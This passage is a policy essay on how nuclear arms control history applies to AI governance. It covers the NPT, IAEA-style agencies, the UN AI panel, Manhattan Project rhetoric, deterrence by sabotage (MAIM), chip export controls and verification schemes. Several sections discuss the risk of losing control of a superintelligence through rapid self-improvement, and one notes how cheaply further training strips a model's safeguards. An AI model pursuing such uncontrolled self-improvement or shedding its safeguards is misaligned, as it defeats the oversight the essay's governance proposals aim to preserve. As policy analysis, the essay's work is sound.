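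Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen on 19 November. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) criticized the declaration because the same three countries, with Britain and France, had said more about disarmament in 2022, and the five have held formal talks on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results. The day after the meeting, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds yet to speak of renewed talks on nuclear arms control, according to Lenta.ru's *Рябков оценил возможность продолжения переговоров по ядерному разоружению* (2026).

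The NPT's five-yearly review conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, for the third time in a row. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and wanted the conference to condemn the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear plants. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". That may be premature, since members still expressed general support for the treaty and no country has followed North Korea in leaving it.

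Parts of the negotiations were more worrying than the lack of a document. The five recognised nuclear powers worked together to remove specific commitments on their own weapons. In the last round the conference also dropped a paragraph on North Korea's illegal programme, apparently because Russia objected. If Coe and Vaynman are right that the system depended on Washington and Moscow enforcing it together, the loss of their shared interest in doing so matters more than a failed conference. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that competition among the great powers is eroding the whole system, but argues that America, Russia and China still have good reasons to co-operate.

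In June 2025 Israel and the United States, both nuclear-armed, bombed the nuclear sites of Iran, an NPT member. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be running, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). Further strikes hit nuclear facilities in the war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

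Bombing can destroy a plant, but a government that has been bombed has less reason to admit inspectors. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq later began a secret enrichment programme. Iran has not let the IAEA return to any of the bombed sites since June 2025. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran declared in 2025 and inspectors have never seen. By November 2026, the agency had been unable for a year and a half to account for Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade.

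## 2000–2023: researchers and companies adopt the comparison

Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was one of the first people to apply nuclear history to AI, in his Wired magazine article *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). He was more interested in the plan that failed in 1946 than in the treaties that came later. Joy feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology (machines built molecule by molecule) and robotics because each might produce things that could copy themselves. He thought computers might be powerful enough for an intelligent robot by 2030.

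Joy's remedy was "relinquishment", meaning that people should stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. He saw the Acheson-Lilienthal plan as an early form of this, since it would have had countries hand their dangerous nuclear work to an international agency. He thought the world had very quickly lost its chance to avoid an arms race. But he also quoted the historian Richard Rhodes, who believed that Stalin would almost certainly have refused the plan, so it is unclear how much of a chance there was.

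Joy found a more hopeful example in biological weapons. The United States stopped developing them unilaterally because they were hard to invent but easy to copy, so American research could have ended up arming terrorists. The Soviet Union joined the international ban that followed in 1972 but secretly expanded its own programme, so the case is better evidence for unilateral restraint than for a treaty without inspectors.

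Joy admitted that the nuclear problem of 1945 was simpler. Civilian and military nuclear work were reasonably separate, instruments could detect tests and radioactivity, and governments could keep the research in national laboratories. By contrast, companies were developing the new technologies for profit, and ideas, unlike uranium, need no mining or refining. He expected that inspectors would need access to computer networks as well as buildings, and that companies would resist inspections because they would have to reveal trade secrets.

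Joy also thought there might be less warning. The last step in building the bomb was large and difficult, but a breakthrough in self-copying machines could come suddenly. He complained that the Pugwash conferences, where scientists have discussed arms control since 1957, began about 15 years too late. This is a little unfair to the physicists, because Bohr and Bush were arguing for international control by 1944 but could not persuade their governments.

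### Maas's three lessons for military AI

Governments first discussed limits on AI because of weapons. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) traces the effort to a 2009 campaign group and a UN investigator's 2013 call for a moratorium on robotic weapons. A UN group of government experts has met on the subject every year since 2017. It has made little progress, partly because its members cannot agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon or as "meaningful human control" over one. The countries most able to use such weapons have generally been the least willing to accept limits.

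In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, Maas (2019) used three lessons from nuclear history to argue for a less gloomy view than was common in these debates. Many people assumed that an AI arms race was inevitable and that governments would ignore any rule that went against their interests.

The first was that norms can slow the spread of a weapon once governments build them into treaties and organisations. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, points to the shame now attached to seeking a bomb outside the NPT. Such a norm can matter because governments want weapons for prestige and domestic politics as well as security. But shame works best when people find the weapon repellent. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, argue that countries weigh a weapon's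 military value against how horrible it is, and that limits also have to be feasible. Chesterman notes that many governments have quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of autonomous weapons because they sympathise with its cause. That suggests military AI does not yet horrify governments enough to outweigh its usefulness.

Maas's second lesson was that organised networks of experts, which political scientists call epistemic communities, can bring about arms control. These experts agree on how a danger works before officials have formed a view, and can pass the same ideas to rival governments. McNamara sees a parallel in the AI developers who have warned the public about their own work, but observes that they have closer ties to commercial interests than the nuclear scientists on government programmes had. A developer who calls for regulation may be sincere and still favour rules that suit an employer.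 In a later book, Maas relies on small groups of like-minded people to establish norms that other countries then adopt, but Chesterman doubts there is time for this.

The third lesson concerned what the sociologist Charles Perrow called "normal accidents", failures that nobody can entirely prevent because they arise in complicated systems whose parts affect one another too quickly for operators to follow. Maas expected many military uses of AI to be prone to them, and concluded that promises of meaningful human control are largely inadequate. A soldier who must approve every attack may have only seconds to decide, and may depend on the same software for information about the target. If Maas is right, the safeguard that the UN experts have spent years trying to define would not be enough. Such accidents can also happen in countries that already have the technology, so preventing its spread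 would not remove the danger.

*AI for Peace* (Roberts, 2019), an article for an American commission on AI and national security, took Eisenhower's 1953 speech as a model. So the idea of adapting the bargain behind the IAEA was in circulation before chatbots were widely used.

### The proposals of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and it reached 100 million users within months. Politicians who had ignored AI wanted to know how dangerous it was. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) call nuclear weapons the obvious comparison for people who saw in AI both great promise and a risk of mass destruction.

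In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate that an agency should license the most capable models, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses American power stations. On 22 May he and two colleagues, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the world would probably also need an international body like the IAEA for superintelligence. It would inspect the largest projects, require audits, test whether the projects met safety standards and restrict how companies used the results. Governments could track chips and electricity to find these projects.

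The proposal placed little burden on OpenAI at the time. The three men wanted to exempt less capable models from these controls, and thought the risks of the AI then on sale were similar to those of other internet technologies. They may have believed everything they wrote, as the consultants of 1946 did. Still, Chesterman observes that technology companies have increasingly accepted regulation in theory while opposing specific proposals.

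Eight days later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. It called reducing the danger of human extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading developers.

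The 2023 statement was powerful because of who signed it, and they could all sign because it proposed no specific policy. People who wanted to ban superintelligence and people who were racing to build it could both agree that the risk deserved priority. The Franck Report of 1945 had fewer signatures but made specific recommendations. The 2023 statement likened AI to nuclear weapons only in the scale of the possible harm. Other people concluded that the same institutions would suit both.

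The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said in June 2023 that he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member countries could create one. That autumn Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and the political scientist Graham Allison argued in *The Path to AI Arms Control* that America and China had to work together to avert catastrophe. They began with nuclear history, noting that nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which hardly anyone had expected.

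The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration in which they acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to keep meeting and to support scientific work on the risks, but they created no agency and accepted no binding limits.

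The Bletchley summit led several governments to set up institutes to study and test AI, but Chesterman describes the "whiplash" that followed. Within two years the British and American institutes had dropped the word "safety" from their names, and many attendees of the 2025 Paris summit thought it was more a trade show for AI than a meeting about managing it. The next host, India, put more emphasis on sharing the benefits among countries.

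### What an IAEA for AI would do

Supporters of the idea do not all want to copy the same parts of the IAEA. Hatz found proposals for an agency that would set standards, inspect, do technical research, promote safe use and help countries co-operate.

Setting standards would be the easiest IAEA function to copy. The IAEA publishes detailed advice on nuclear safety, and governments mostly decide for themselves whether to turn it into law. An AI agency could publish similar advice on testing models or protecting their weights from theft, though it would have to revise it far more often.

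OpenAI wanted inspection most. Its version of the IAEA would have been considerably stronger than the real agency, which cannot close a power station or forbid a government to build one. An agency that could restrict the use of a commercial product would be closer to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but with authority over many countries.

An AI inspectorate would also have to start with the two most powerful governments, because the most capable AI models come from American and Chinese companies. In 1968, the United States and the Soviet Union could promote the NPT knowing that inspectors would mainly visit other countries' plants. Neither accepted anything like what an AI inspectorate would require, which makes the IAEA a less encouraging precedent than its supporters tend to assume.

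The third function, sharing benefits, gave most countries a reason to accept inspection of their nuclear plants. OpenAI gave it little attention in its proposal. Governments without advanced AI industries care about it a great deal, and they would have little reason to help enforce rules that only protected others' lead in AI. In 2024 the UN estimated that about a hundred countries belonged to none of the seven most important international agreements on AI.

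### The objections and the replies to them

Critics argue that AI, unlike nuclear weapons after Hiroshima, poses no agreed danger for an agency to prevent. McNamara notes that some experts see little hard evidence of a threat to human existence. One difference Klyman and Piliero list is that AI had not yet caused mass deaths. The lack of agreement seems to explain well why governments have not acted, but agreement may matter less than the critics think. Nearly everyone accepted in 1946 that atomic bombs were terrible, and the negotiations failed anyway. Chesterman cites climate change as another warning, because the scientific consensus is fairly clear and governments still find it hard to act.

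Another objection is that AI has no equivalent of fissile material, which inspectors can weigh. Klyman and Piliero add that nuclear technology has a clear boundary between peaceful and military use. A country can run a power station on imported fuel without enriching uranium or separating plutonium, and the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries meant to maintain that boundary. AI has no such boundary, because the same model may help a chemist design a medicine and a terrorist make a nerve agent. It is also cheap to remove a model's safeguards by training it further on dangerous data. And there are many developers to watch. Companies produced 51 notable models in 2023, and governments produced two.

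The boundary between peaceful and military nuclear work is less clear than this suggests. The consultants of 1946 rejected inspection partly because the two shared so many steps, and the long dispute with Iran has been about enrichment that its government calls peaceful. Governments made the boundary more useful over several decades by choosing safer reactors and controlling exports. Hatz cites two researchers who hope for something similar in AI. Mauricio Baker argues that checking an AI agreement could be about as hard as checking past nuclear agreements if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments develop the methods in advance. The other, Hickey, studied the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and recommends designing AI systems so that outsiders can tell permitted ones from forbidden ones. Both proposals require years of technical work before negotiators could rely on them,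 which is a reason to start early even if a treaty is far off.

The last main objection is that the IAEA cannot enforce its own rules. It can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where any of the five recognised nuclear powers can block a response. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, said in September 2026 that he had been forced to withdraw inspectors from Iran, according to Anadolu's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu* (2026). The inspectors had checked nothing there in person for more than six months, apart from one visit to a power station in June.

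Supporters can reply that Lilienthal didn't expect the authority he proposed to stop a determined government either, only to give other countries time to respond. This reply is weaker for AI, because the 1946 consultants counted on about a year's warning, while someone who has copied a finished model may be able to use it immediately.

Some researchers have therefore given up on a single agency and would combine functions from several organisations, including the international bodies for civil aviation and climate science. Klyman and Piliero would limit what governments do with AI and worry less about who has it. They cite a 1972 agreement that keeps warships from dangerous manoeuvres near each other, and a 2015 promise by America and China not to steal commercial secrets by hacking. Neither needed inspectors, but within a few years American officials accused China of breaking the 2015 promise.

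Klyman and Piliero also recommend sharing safety technology with rivals, as they say America did with the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Jeffrey Ding's study of such co-operation, which Hatz summarises, found that sharing more complex technologies requires close technical contact and a lot of trust, because each side risks revealing secrets. Sharing may therefore work well only for simple tools.

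### What the United Nations created

Guterres appointed an advisory body on AI in October 2023. Its final report, in September 2024, left an agency with powers of inspection and enforcement for later, in case the risks grew. Chesterman, the body's principal researcher, had himself proposed an agency modelled on the IAEA in 2021. He recalls that when governments met at the UN the month the report came out, there was "no appetite and even less money" for anything so ambitious.

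Chesterman thinks that major changes to international institutions need a crisis, and he gives the IAEA as an example. The IAEA is not a very good example, since it opened twelve years after Hiroshima. The UN created its first Atomic Energy Commission within six months of the bombing, so that body fits his argument better, although it achieved nothing.

Governments settled for a scientific panel and a regular conference. The General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025, more than two years after Guterres endorsed an agency. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) describes the panel's mandate. Its forty experts serve in a personal capacity and write annual reports that may inform policy but not prescribe it. The reports cover only non-military AI, so they leave out the weapons that Maas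 wrote about.

The panel first met on 3 March 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), though Chesterman gives July. Its preliminary report came out on 1 July. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence about a risk is clear. Bengio, who chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, said science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm.

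The UN does not review or approve the panel's findings. This protects the scientists from political pressure but makes their conclusions easier for governments to ignore. Governments approve the main summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line. That process is slow and sometimes weakens the summaries, but it makes the results awkward for governments to disown.

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that Guterres called for a global governance mechanism and wider access to AI, and that delegates wanted to move from abstract ethics to practical measures. The second dialogue will be in New York in May 2027, according to Xinhua. In September the panel published its first brief on a particular incident and suggested that AI safety might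 be becoming a matter of collective security. The panel can investigate and warn but has no power to inspect companies.

The comparison still appeals to some people at the UN. AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (September 2026) reported that a candidate to succeed Guterres had made it. In October, Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy told Lenta.ru that an AI counterpart of the IAEA was unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control.

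Grossi, who runs the IAEA, is also doubtful. He told RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency, in July 2026 that he was no great supporter of what people call AI governance, because nobody could put everything happening in Russia, China and America "in one bag" and pretend to govern it. He would rather work with the leading companies to get certain minimum guarantees, as the IAEA does with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company. But the IAEA deals with nuclear companies under agreements their governments have signed, and no worldwide body has such agreements for AI.

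## 2024–2025: plans modelled on the Manhattan Project, deterrence and control of materials

Between July 2024 and March 2025, American writers on AI policy published three prominent plans based on different lessons from nuclear history. A commission that advises Congress wanted the government to race to build the most powerful AI, as it had once raced to build the bomb. A legal researcher proposed that America and its allies share the benefits of AI with countries that accepted limits on it, as Eisenhower had proposed for atomic energy. Three writers with close ties to the industry expected the great powers to threaten sabotage to stop each other from building superintelligence, much as fear of retaliation had restrained them in the Cold War. All of them wanted governments to act soon, but no government could have followed all three plans at once.

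### The call for a new Manhattan Project

In the first recommendation of its *Comprehensive List of the Commission’s 2024 Recommendations* (2024), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every area of thought and better than the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what most writers call superintelligence.

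The commission recommended that Congress fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted Congress to have the defence secretary give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority in American military procurement, so that suppliers had to fill those orders first. The commission set no budget or deadline, and did not mention safety or an agreement with China in its recommendation. A year later, its *Comprehensive List of the Commission’s 2025 Recommendations* (2025) opened with a more mundane proposal for a single agency to deal with China's evasion of export controls and sanctions.

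Gibbons notes that Chris Wright, the Trump administration's energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. His department posted that "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN", as quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*. The department runs the laboratories that grew out of the wartime project, so the comparison adds to its own prestige as well as AI's.

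The White House also likened its Genesis Mission, a programme for using AI in science, to the Manhattan Project. In *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”*, a column for the Chinese outlet Caixin, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) thinks such comparisons are meant to create urgency and drama and also to reassure people. The reassurance presumably comes from knowing that America built the bomb first and won the war. Tooze objects that the comparisons give a sanitised picture of the danger.

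If urgency means spending heavily and moving fast, the Manhattan Project is the best example in nuclear history. But the German programme it was meant to beat was fading, and Soviet spies stole the project's secrets. A government that wants to copy the project should first find out what its rival is doing, and should expect its own secrets to leak.

Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether racing is dangerous in itself in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers for the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell how far ahead their rivals are, and that a faster, more open race would shorten it. Brundage replies that competition already makes companies cut corners on safety,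 and that the consequences will get worse as AI becomes more capable. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open, and a Manhattan Project is a poor way to achieve that. The original was so secret that Truman was fully briefed on it only after becoming president.

### Deterrence by sabotage

The most detailed attack on the commission's plan was *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), written by three people who also want America to stay ahead in AI. They imagine the project as a compound in the American desert. They argue that satellites would easily find it, that many of its best researchers would have to be Chinese nationals, and that China would not wait passively for America to finish. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the AI data company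 Scale AI.

The case for deterrence starts from the claim that a superintelligence built by one country would threaten all the others, whether or not the builder kept control of it. A builder that kept control could dominate its rivals, and losing control would endanger everyone. Other governments would therefore have good reason to stop such a project before it succeeded.

The danger might also develop quickly. Suppose a company had an AI that did first-rate AI research at 100 times human speed, and ran 10,000 copies of it. Even if this sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year. Hendrycks and colleagues call this an intelligence recursion, and think that running one at full speed would probably lead to a loss of control. They fear that officials might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control if they thought the alternative was losing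 to a rival.

A government that wanted to stop a rival's AI project could begin by spying, then have insiders or hackers secretly sabotage its training. If that failed, it could openly attack the computers that run a data centre's cooling or power supply. The last option short of a wider war would be a missile strike. Protecting a project against all this would be very hard. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would not keep out hackers or disloyal employees.

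Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that any country seeking an AI monopoly should expect others to disable its project, and that this expectation should deter it from trying. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return. They believe MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

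Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM would need some upkeep, however. They say governments should make clear which actions would bring which response, improve their ability to sabotage AI projects by hacking so that they need not use missiles, and build large data centres far from cities. They also want governments to agree not to fortify data centres, on the model of the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. They present MAIM as a source of stability that needs no lengthy treaty talks, but the treaty they cite was signed 27 years after Hiroshima.

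Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would be as stable a deterrent as the threat of nuclear retaliation. If developers learned to protect their projects against hackers and other saboteurs, rivals could stop them only with missile strikes, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that this would be dangerously unstable. Better security, which developers need anyway to keep criminals from stealing their models, would then make war more likely.

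In the RAND collection, Karl Mueller asks how governments could discourage attacks on their AI projects and finds several problems with relying on threats. A country that quietly corrupted a training run, unlike one that launched a missile strike, might never be identified, so the victim would have nobody to punish. Small attacks are also hard to deter because a threat to start a major war over one is not believable. And a country losing the race might welcome an exchange of sabotage that set both sides back.

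Mueller also points out that America's AI industry is large, spread out and mostly privately owned. That makes it hard to cripple, and hard for the government to deliberately keep vulnerable to reassure China.

Another contributor, the political scientist James Fearon, doubts the premise that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a nuclear power's survival. He thinks advanced AI is unlikely to let a country destroy all of a well-prepared opponent's nuclear weapons at once or stop every missile fired in return. Nobody could test such a plan in advance, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons or find other ways to deliver them. If Fearon is right, China and America would each be safe from invasion however far behind in AI they fell, and would have less reason to attack data centres. But as Mueller notes, leaders act on what they believe, and AI companies have strong incentives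 to exaggerate what their technology will do.

The name MAIM also suggests the wrong nuclear parallel. Under MAD, a country retaliates after an attack that everybody can see, whereas under MAIM it attacks first because it judges a rival's research too dangerous. This is closer to the bombing of nuclear plants in Iraq in 1981 and Iran in 2025, or to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian enrichment machines and that Hendrycks and colleagues themselves cite. Iraq and Iran both showed that an attack can delay a project but also gives the victim a reason to hide the next one.

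### Chips for Peace

In July 2024, *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposed a bargain modelled on Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech. Member countries would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes, and would share the benefits of safe AI, especially with poorer countries. They would also act together to keep dangerous AI from non-members, mainly by denying them chips and large-scale cloud computing.

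O'Keefe meant each promise to support the others. Sharing benefits would compensate countries for the cost of regulation, and export controls would stop outsiders from gaining an advantage by ignoring the rules. A country that broke its promises could lose its supply of chips.

O'Keefe did not think governments would let an international body regulate their AI companies directly. In O'Keefe's plan, a central organisation would publish standards, and each government would write them into its own law. Experts from the organisation would carry out inspections, members would review one another, and powerful members would use their intelligence services to look for cheating. The scheme is more modest than the world authority proposed in 1946, and governments have accepted much of it in other fields, including nuclear safety and money laundering.

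Sharing the benefits is the weak point. Members might get cheap access to finished models, help adapting them to local needs, computing time or cash. O'Keefe warns that a country could leave the agreement and keep any chips and model weights it had received. Atoms for Peace had the same problem with research reactors, as India's 1974 test showed. Letting countries use a model that runs in someone else's data centre would be safer, since the supplier could cut off access, but it would leave them dependent on the supplier.

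The plan would be easier to start without China, but it might not last without China. O'Keefe says it could at first resemble COCOM, the committee through which America and its allies kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. The Soviet Union helped write the nuclear export rules of 1978, which were meant to keep bombs from third parties. An agreement among America's allies to withhold chips from China would instead be part of the rivalry between America and China, and would give China another reason to make its own chips. O'Keefe acknowledges that China is trying to do this, and leaves open whether non-democracies could join.

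A group run by technologically advanced countries could also widen the gap between them and everyone else. Hatz reports this criticism from Emery-Xu and colleagues, and notes that people have long made the same complaint about the nuclear system. O'Keefe suggests letting poorer countries say what benefits they want and help design the agreement from the beginning. The nuclear powers did little of that in the 1960s, and India did not join the resulting treaty.

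### Chips in place of fissile material

The nonproliferation plans of O'Keefe and of Hendrycks and colleagues both rest on the idea that governments can control chips much as they control fissile material. Developers' need for chips has grown quickly. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that the computing power used to train the leading models grew 1.5-billion-fold in fourteen years, or about 4.5-fold a year.

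O'Keefe reported in 2024 that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) made 90% of advanced AI chips, and that only ASML of the Netherlands could make the machines that print their finest patterns. America and its democratic allies contributed more than 90% of the supply chain's total value. This concentration may make chips easier to control than uranium, which is found in many countries.

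Horowitz and Kahn think this advantage is temporary. Chinese companies have a strong financial reason to catch up, and they may not need to match the best chips, because slightly older technology is still highly effective and is spreading quickly. Smugglers have also taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China despite American export controls. The Khan network evaded uranium controls too, but a government hiding a bomb programme has far fewer sellers to turn to than a company that wants Nvidia chips.

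Better algorithms weaken the comparison further. Physics sets a minimum for the amount of plutonium that will explode, which is why the IAEA can keep using 8 kilograms as its significant quantity. Nobody knows of a similar minimum for the computing power that a dangerous AI model needs, and the amount required for a given ability keeps falling as researchers find more efficient methods. If it halved every year, matching a model trained with 10²⁵ calculations would take about a thirtieth as many five years later.

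Al Ramiah and colleagues, who want a way to halt large training runs worldwide, accept that any fixed limit on computing power would soon be out of date. They propose that a panel of experts lower the limit whenever a model matches the best earlier results with less computing power. But each reduction would bring more companies and universities under the rules. A limit that at first affected a handful of companies could eventually affect thousands of organisations, making inspection much harder.

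Chip controls are expensive because chips have many civilian uses, while few businesses need highly enriched uranium and hardly anyone loses money when governments restrict it. O'Keefe calls this difference the most glaring flaw in the comparison. The American government ran into the problem when the Biden administration sorted countries into tiers with different limits on chip imports. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), discussing a replacement, warned that overly strict controls would cut American companies off from important markets and probably slow AI development. It recommended keeping a system of tiers, with better treatment for partners such as India, Israel and Poland and more effort against smuggling.

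Because chip controls do little about copied models, Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend protecting model weights from theft and making AI systems refuse dangerous requests. Their nonproliferation plan mainly targets terrorists and small hostile states. It is probably more realistic than a plan to stop China, because most terrorists could not train a frontier model even if they could buy some chips. But it fails if a company publishes the weights of a model good at designing weapons, because anyone could then download them.

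Chips are a reasonable counterpart to fissile material if the aim is to slow the development of new frontier models for some years. Even Horowitz and Kahn agree that export controls give a country time before its competitors catch up, and say the question is then how to use that time. This is a much weaker claim than saying chip controls could do what uranium controls have done since the 1970s. But it makes timing more important, because the controls are probably most effective while few companies can make the chips and training still takes enormous numbers of them.

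### What inspectors would need to see

A longer-lasting agreement would need ways for each side to verify that the other was complying. Mauricio Baker drew a hopeful comparison with nuclear inspection in 2023, but O'Keefe was less sure a year later. Engineers had ideas for chips that could prove how they had been used without revealing secrets, but nobody knew whether a determined government could get around them.

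Al Ramiah and colleagues compiled eleven such ideas, most of them from researchers at MIRI. Some would change the chips themselves, for example so that a chip stops working without a current licence, or works only in a fixed group and cannot be linked into a larger cluster by its owner. Others would use a worldwide register to track chips from factory to buyer, or limit how many chips factories could make. The hardware changes are the least ready, and the whole scheme assumes that governments want it to work.

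One possible limit would apply to any training run of more than 10²⁵ calculations, and another to any cluster capable of 10²⁰ calculations a second. A cluster of that size working at full capacity would reach the training limit in 100,000 seconds, or a little over a day. In practice it would take longer, but inspectors who visited once a month could still miss the entire run. They would need records that the machines produced continuously and that nobody could alter.

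Daley considers an agreement of this kind between the United States and China. Each would declare in advance any training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it. The agreement would provide only warning, since neither country would have to stop building more powerful models. A joint office would compare records of chip use with lists of who owned the chips, and ask for access if something looked wrong. Daley thinks both governments might want this if they expected the race to continue and thought a small lead would not last. A government that expected its lead to become permanent would have no reason to give warning.

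Even this limited agreement could expose secrets, because records detailed enough to show that a country is complying may also reveal to a rival what that country is working on. AI makes the problem worse because an inspector with better AI can learn more from the same records. That helps to catch cheating but makes each government more reluctant to hand the records over. Removing details to protect secrets leaves more doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand stricter checks. American and Soviet negotiators faced a simpler version of this problem in 1963, when they argued over whether to allow three or seven inspections.

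Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, political scientists who contributed to the RAND collection, think the secrecy problem rules out most arms control for AI. Nearly every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so they compare technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones and how much else inspectors would learn by looking closely.

Warships do not look like cargo ships, so governments can limit them without many inspectors. Nuclear plants are harder to judge from outside, but countries could accept inspections because a visit to a power station reveals little about tanks, aircraft or the rest of the economy. Vaynman and Volpe argue that AI is the worst case in both respects. Military and civilian systems can be almost identical, so inspectors would need to see algorithms and training data, which would expose a great deal because armies and companies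 use AI for so many purposes. They call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control, which also includes satellites. When American and Soviet negotiators tried to ban anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, the Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle.

This is a convincing explanation of why nuclear inspection was possible, and a strong objection to any agreement that would allow civilian AI but forbid military AI. The objection is weaker against Daley's agreement, which would cover all large training runs. Inspectors would only have to check how much computing went into a model, not whether it was for military use. Such an agreement would reveal less, but it would also be less effective because it would not cover how anyone used the model afterwards.

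Vaynman and Volpe would rather make military AI easier to recognise. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading countries and companies that would agree, for example, to run military AI on separate hardware or mark it in ways outsiders could detect. They point to long-range missiles and satellite launch rockets, which began as much the same technology. By the 1970s the superpowers were, for practical reasons, putting missiles in underground silos and launching satellites from open pads, so each could easily tell them apart. Companies might join a cartel to win government contracts or avoid being shut out of markets.

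A cartel of this kind could make AI weapons easier to limit, but it would not help much with the danger that worries Hendrycks and O'Keefe most, which is losing control of a superintelligence. That danger would be the same if a company had built the system for civilian customers and everybody knew it.

### Critics of the whole comparison

Horowitz and Kahn think that using nuclear weapons as a model for AI leads people to propose the wrong institutions. They describe the nuclear nonproliferation system as essentially an export cartel, which works only when its members control something that nobody else can get without them, and they see no equivalent in AI. If freely available models can do most of what businesses, criminals and armies want, controlling the few most advanced companies will not prevent much harm. They also argue that although AI may help someone make a weapon of mass destruction,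 a physics doctorate may too, and governments do not regulate degrees as weapons.

They would rather build on institutions that already set standards for widely used technologies, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. That is good advice for most uses of AI, but it is less clear how it would help with a model that was dangerous to build at all, since aviation regulators don't face the risk that one badly designed aircraft could threaten every country.

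Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence might give its first owner a lasting advantage, so that having it or not having it would matter as it does with nuclear weapons. In June 2025 they considered this too vague and unproven to base policy on. Much of their disagreement with Hendrycks and colleagues is therefore about how likely superintelligence is. If it is coming soon, several of Horowitz and Kahn's objections to the nuclear comparison are weaker, though software would still be difficult to control.

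In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject more of the premise. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to adapt. They oppose nonproliferation and want societies to become more resilient, for instance by improving defences against hacking. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and that if AI were confined to a few companies, one failure could do enormous damage. Their point about widespread knowledge is worth taking seriously even if AI progresses much faster than they expected, because a policy that can't be enforced won't work, however great the danger.

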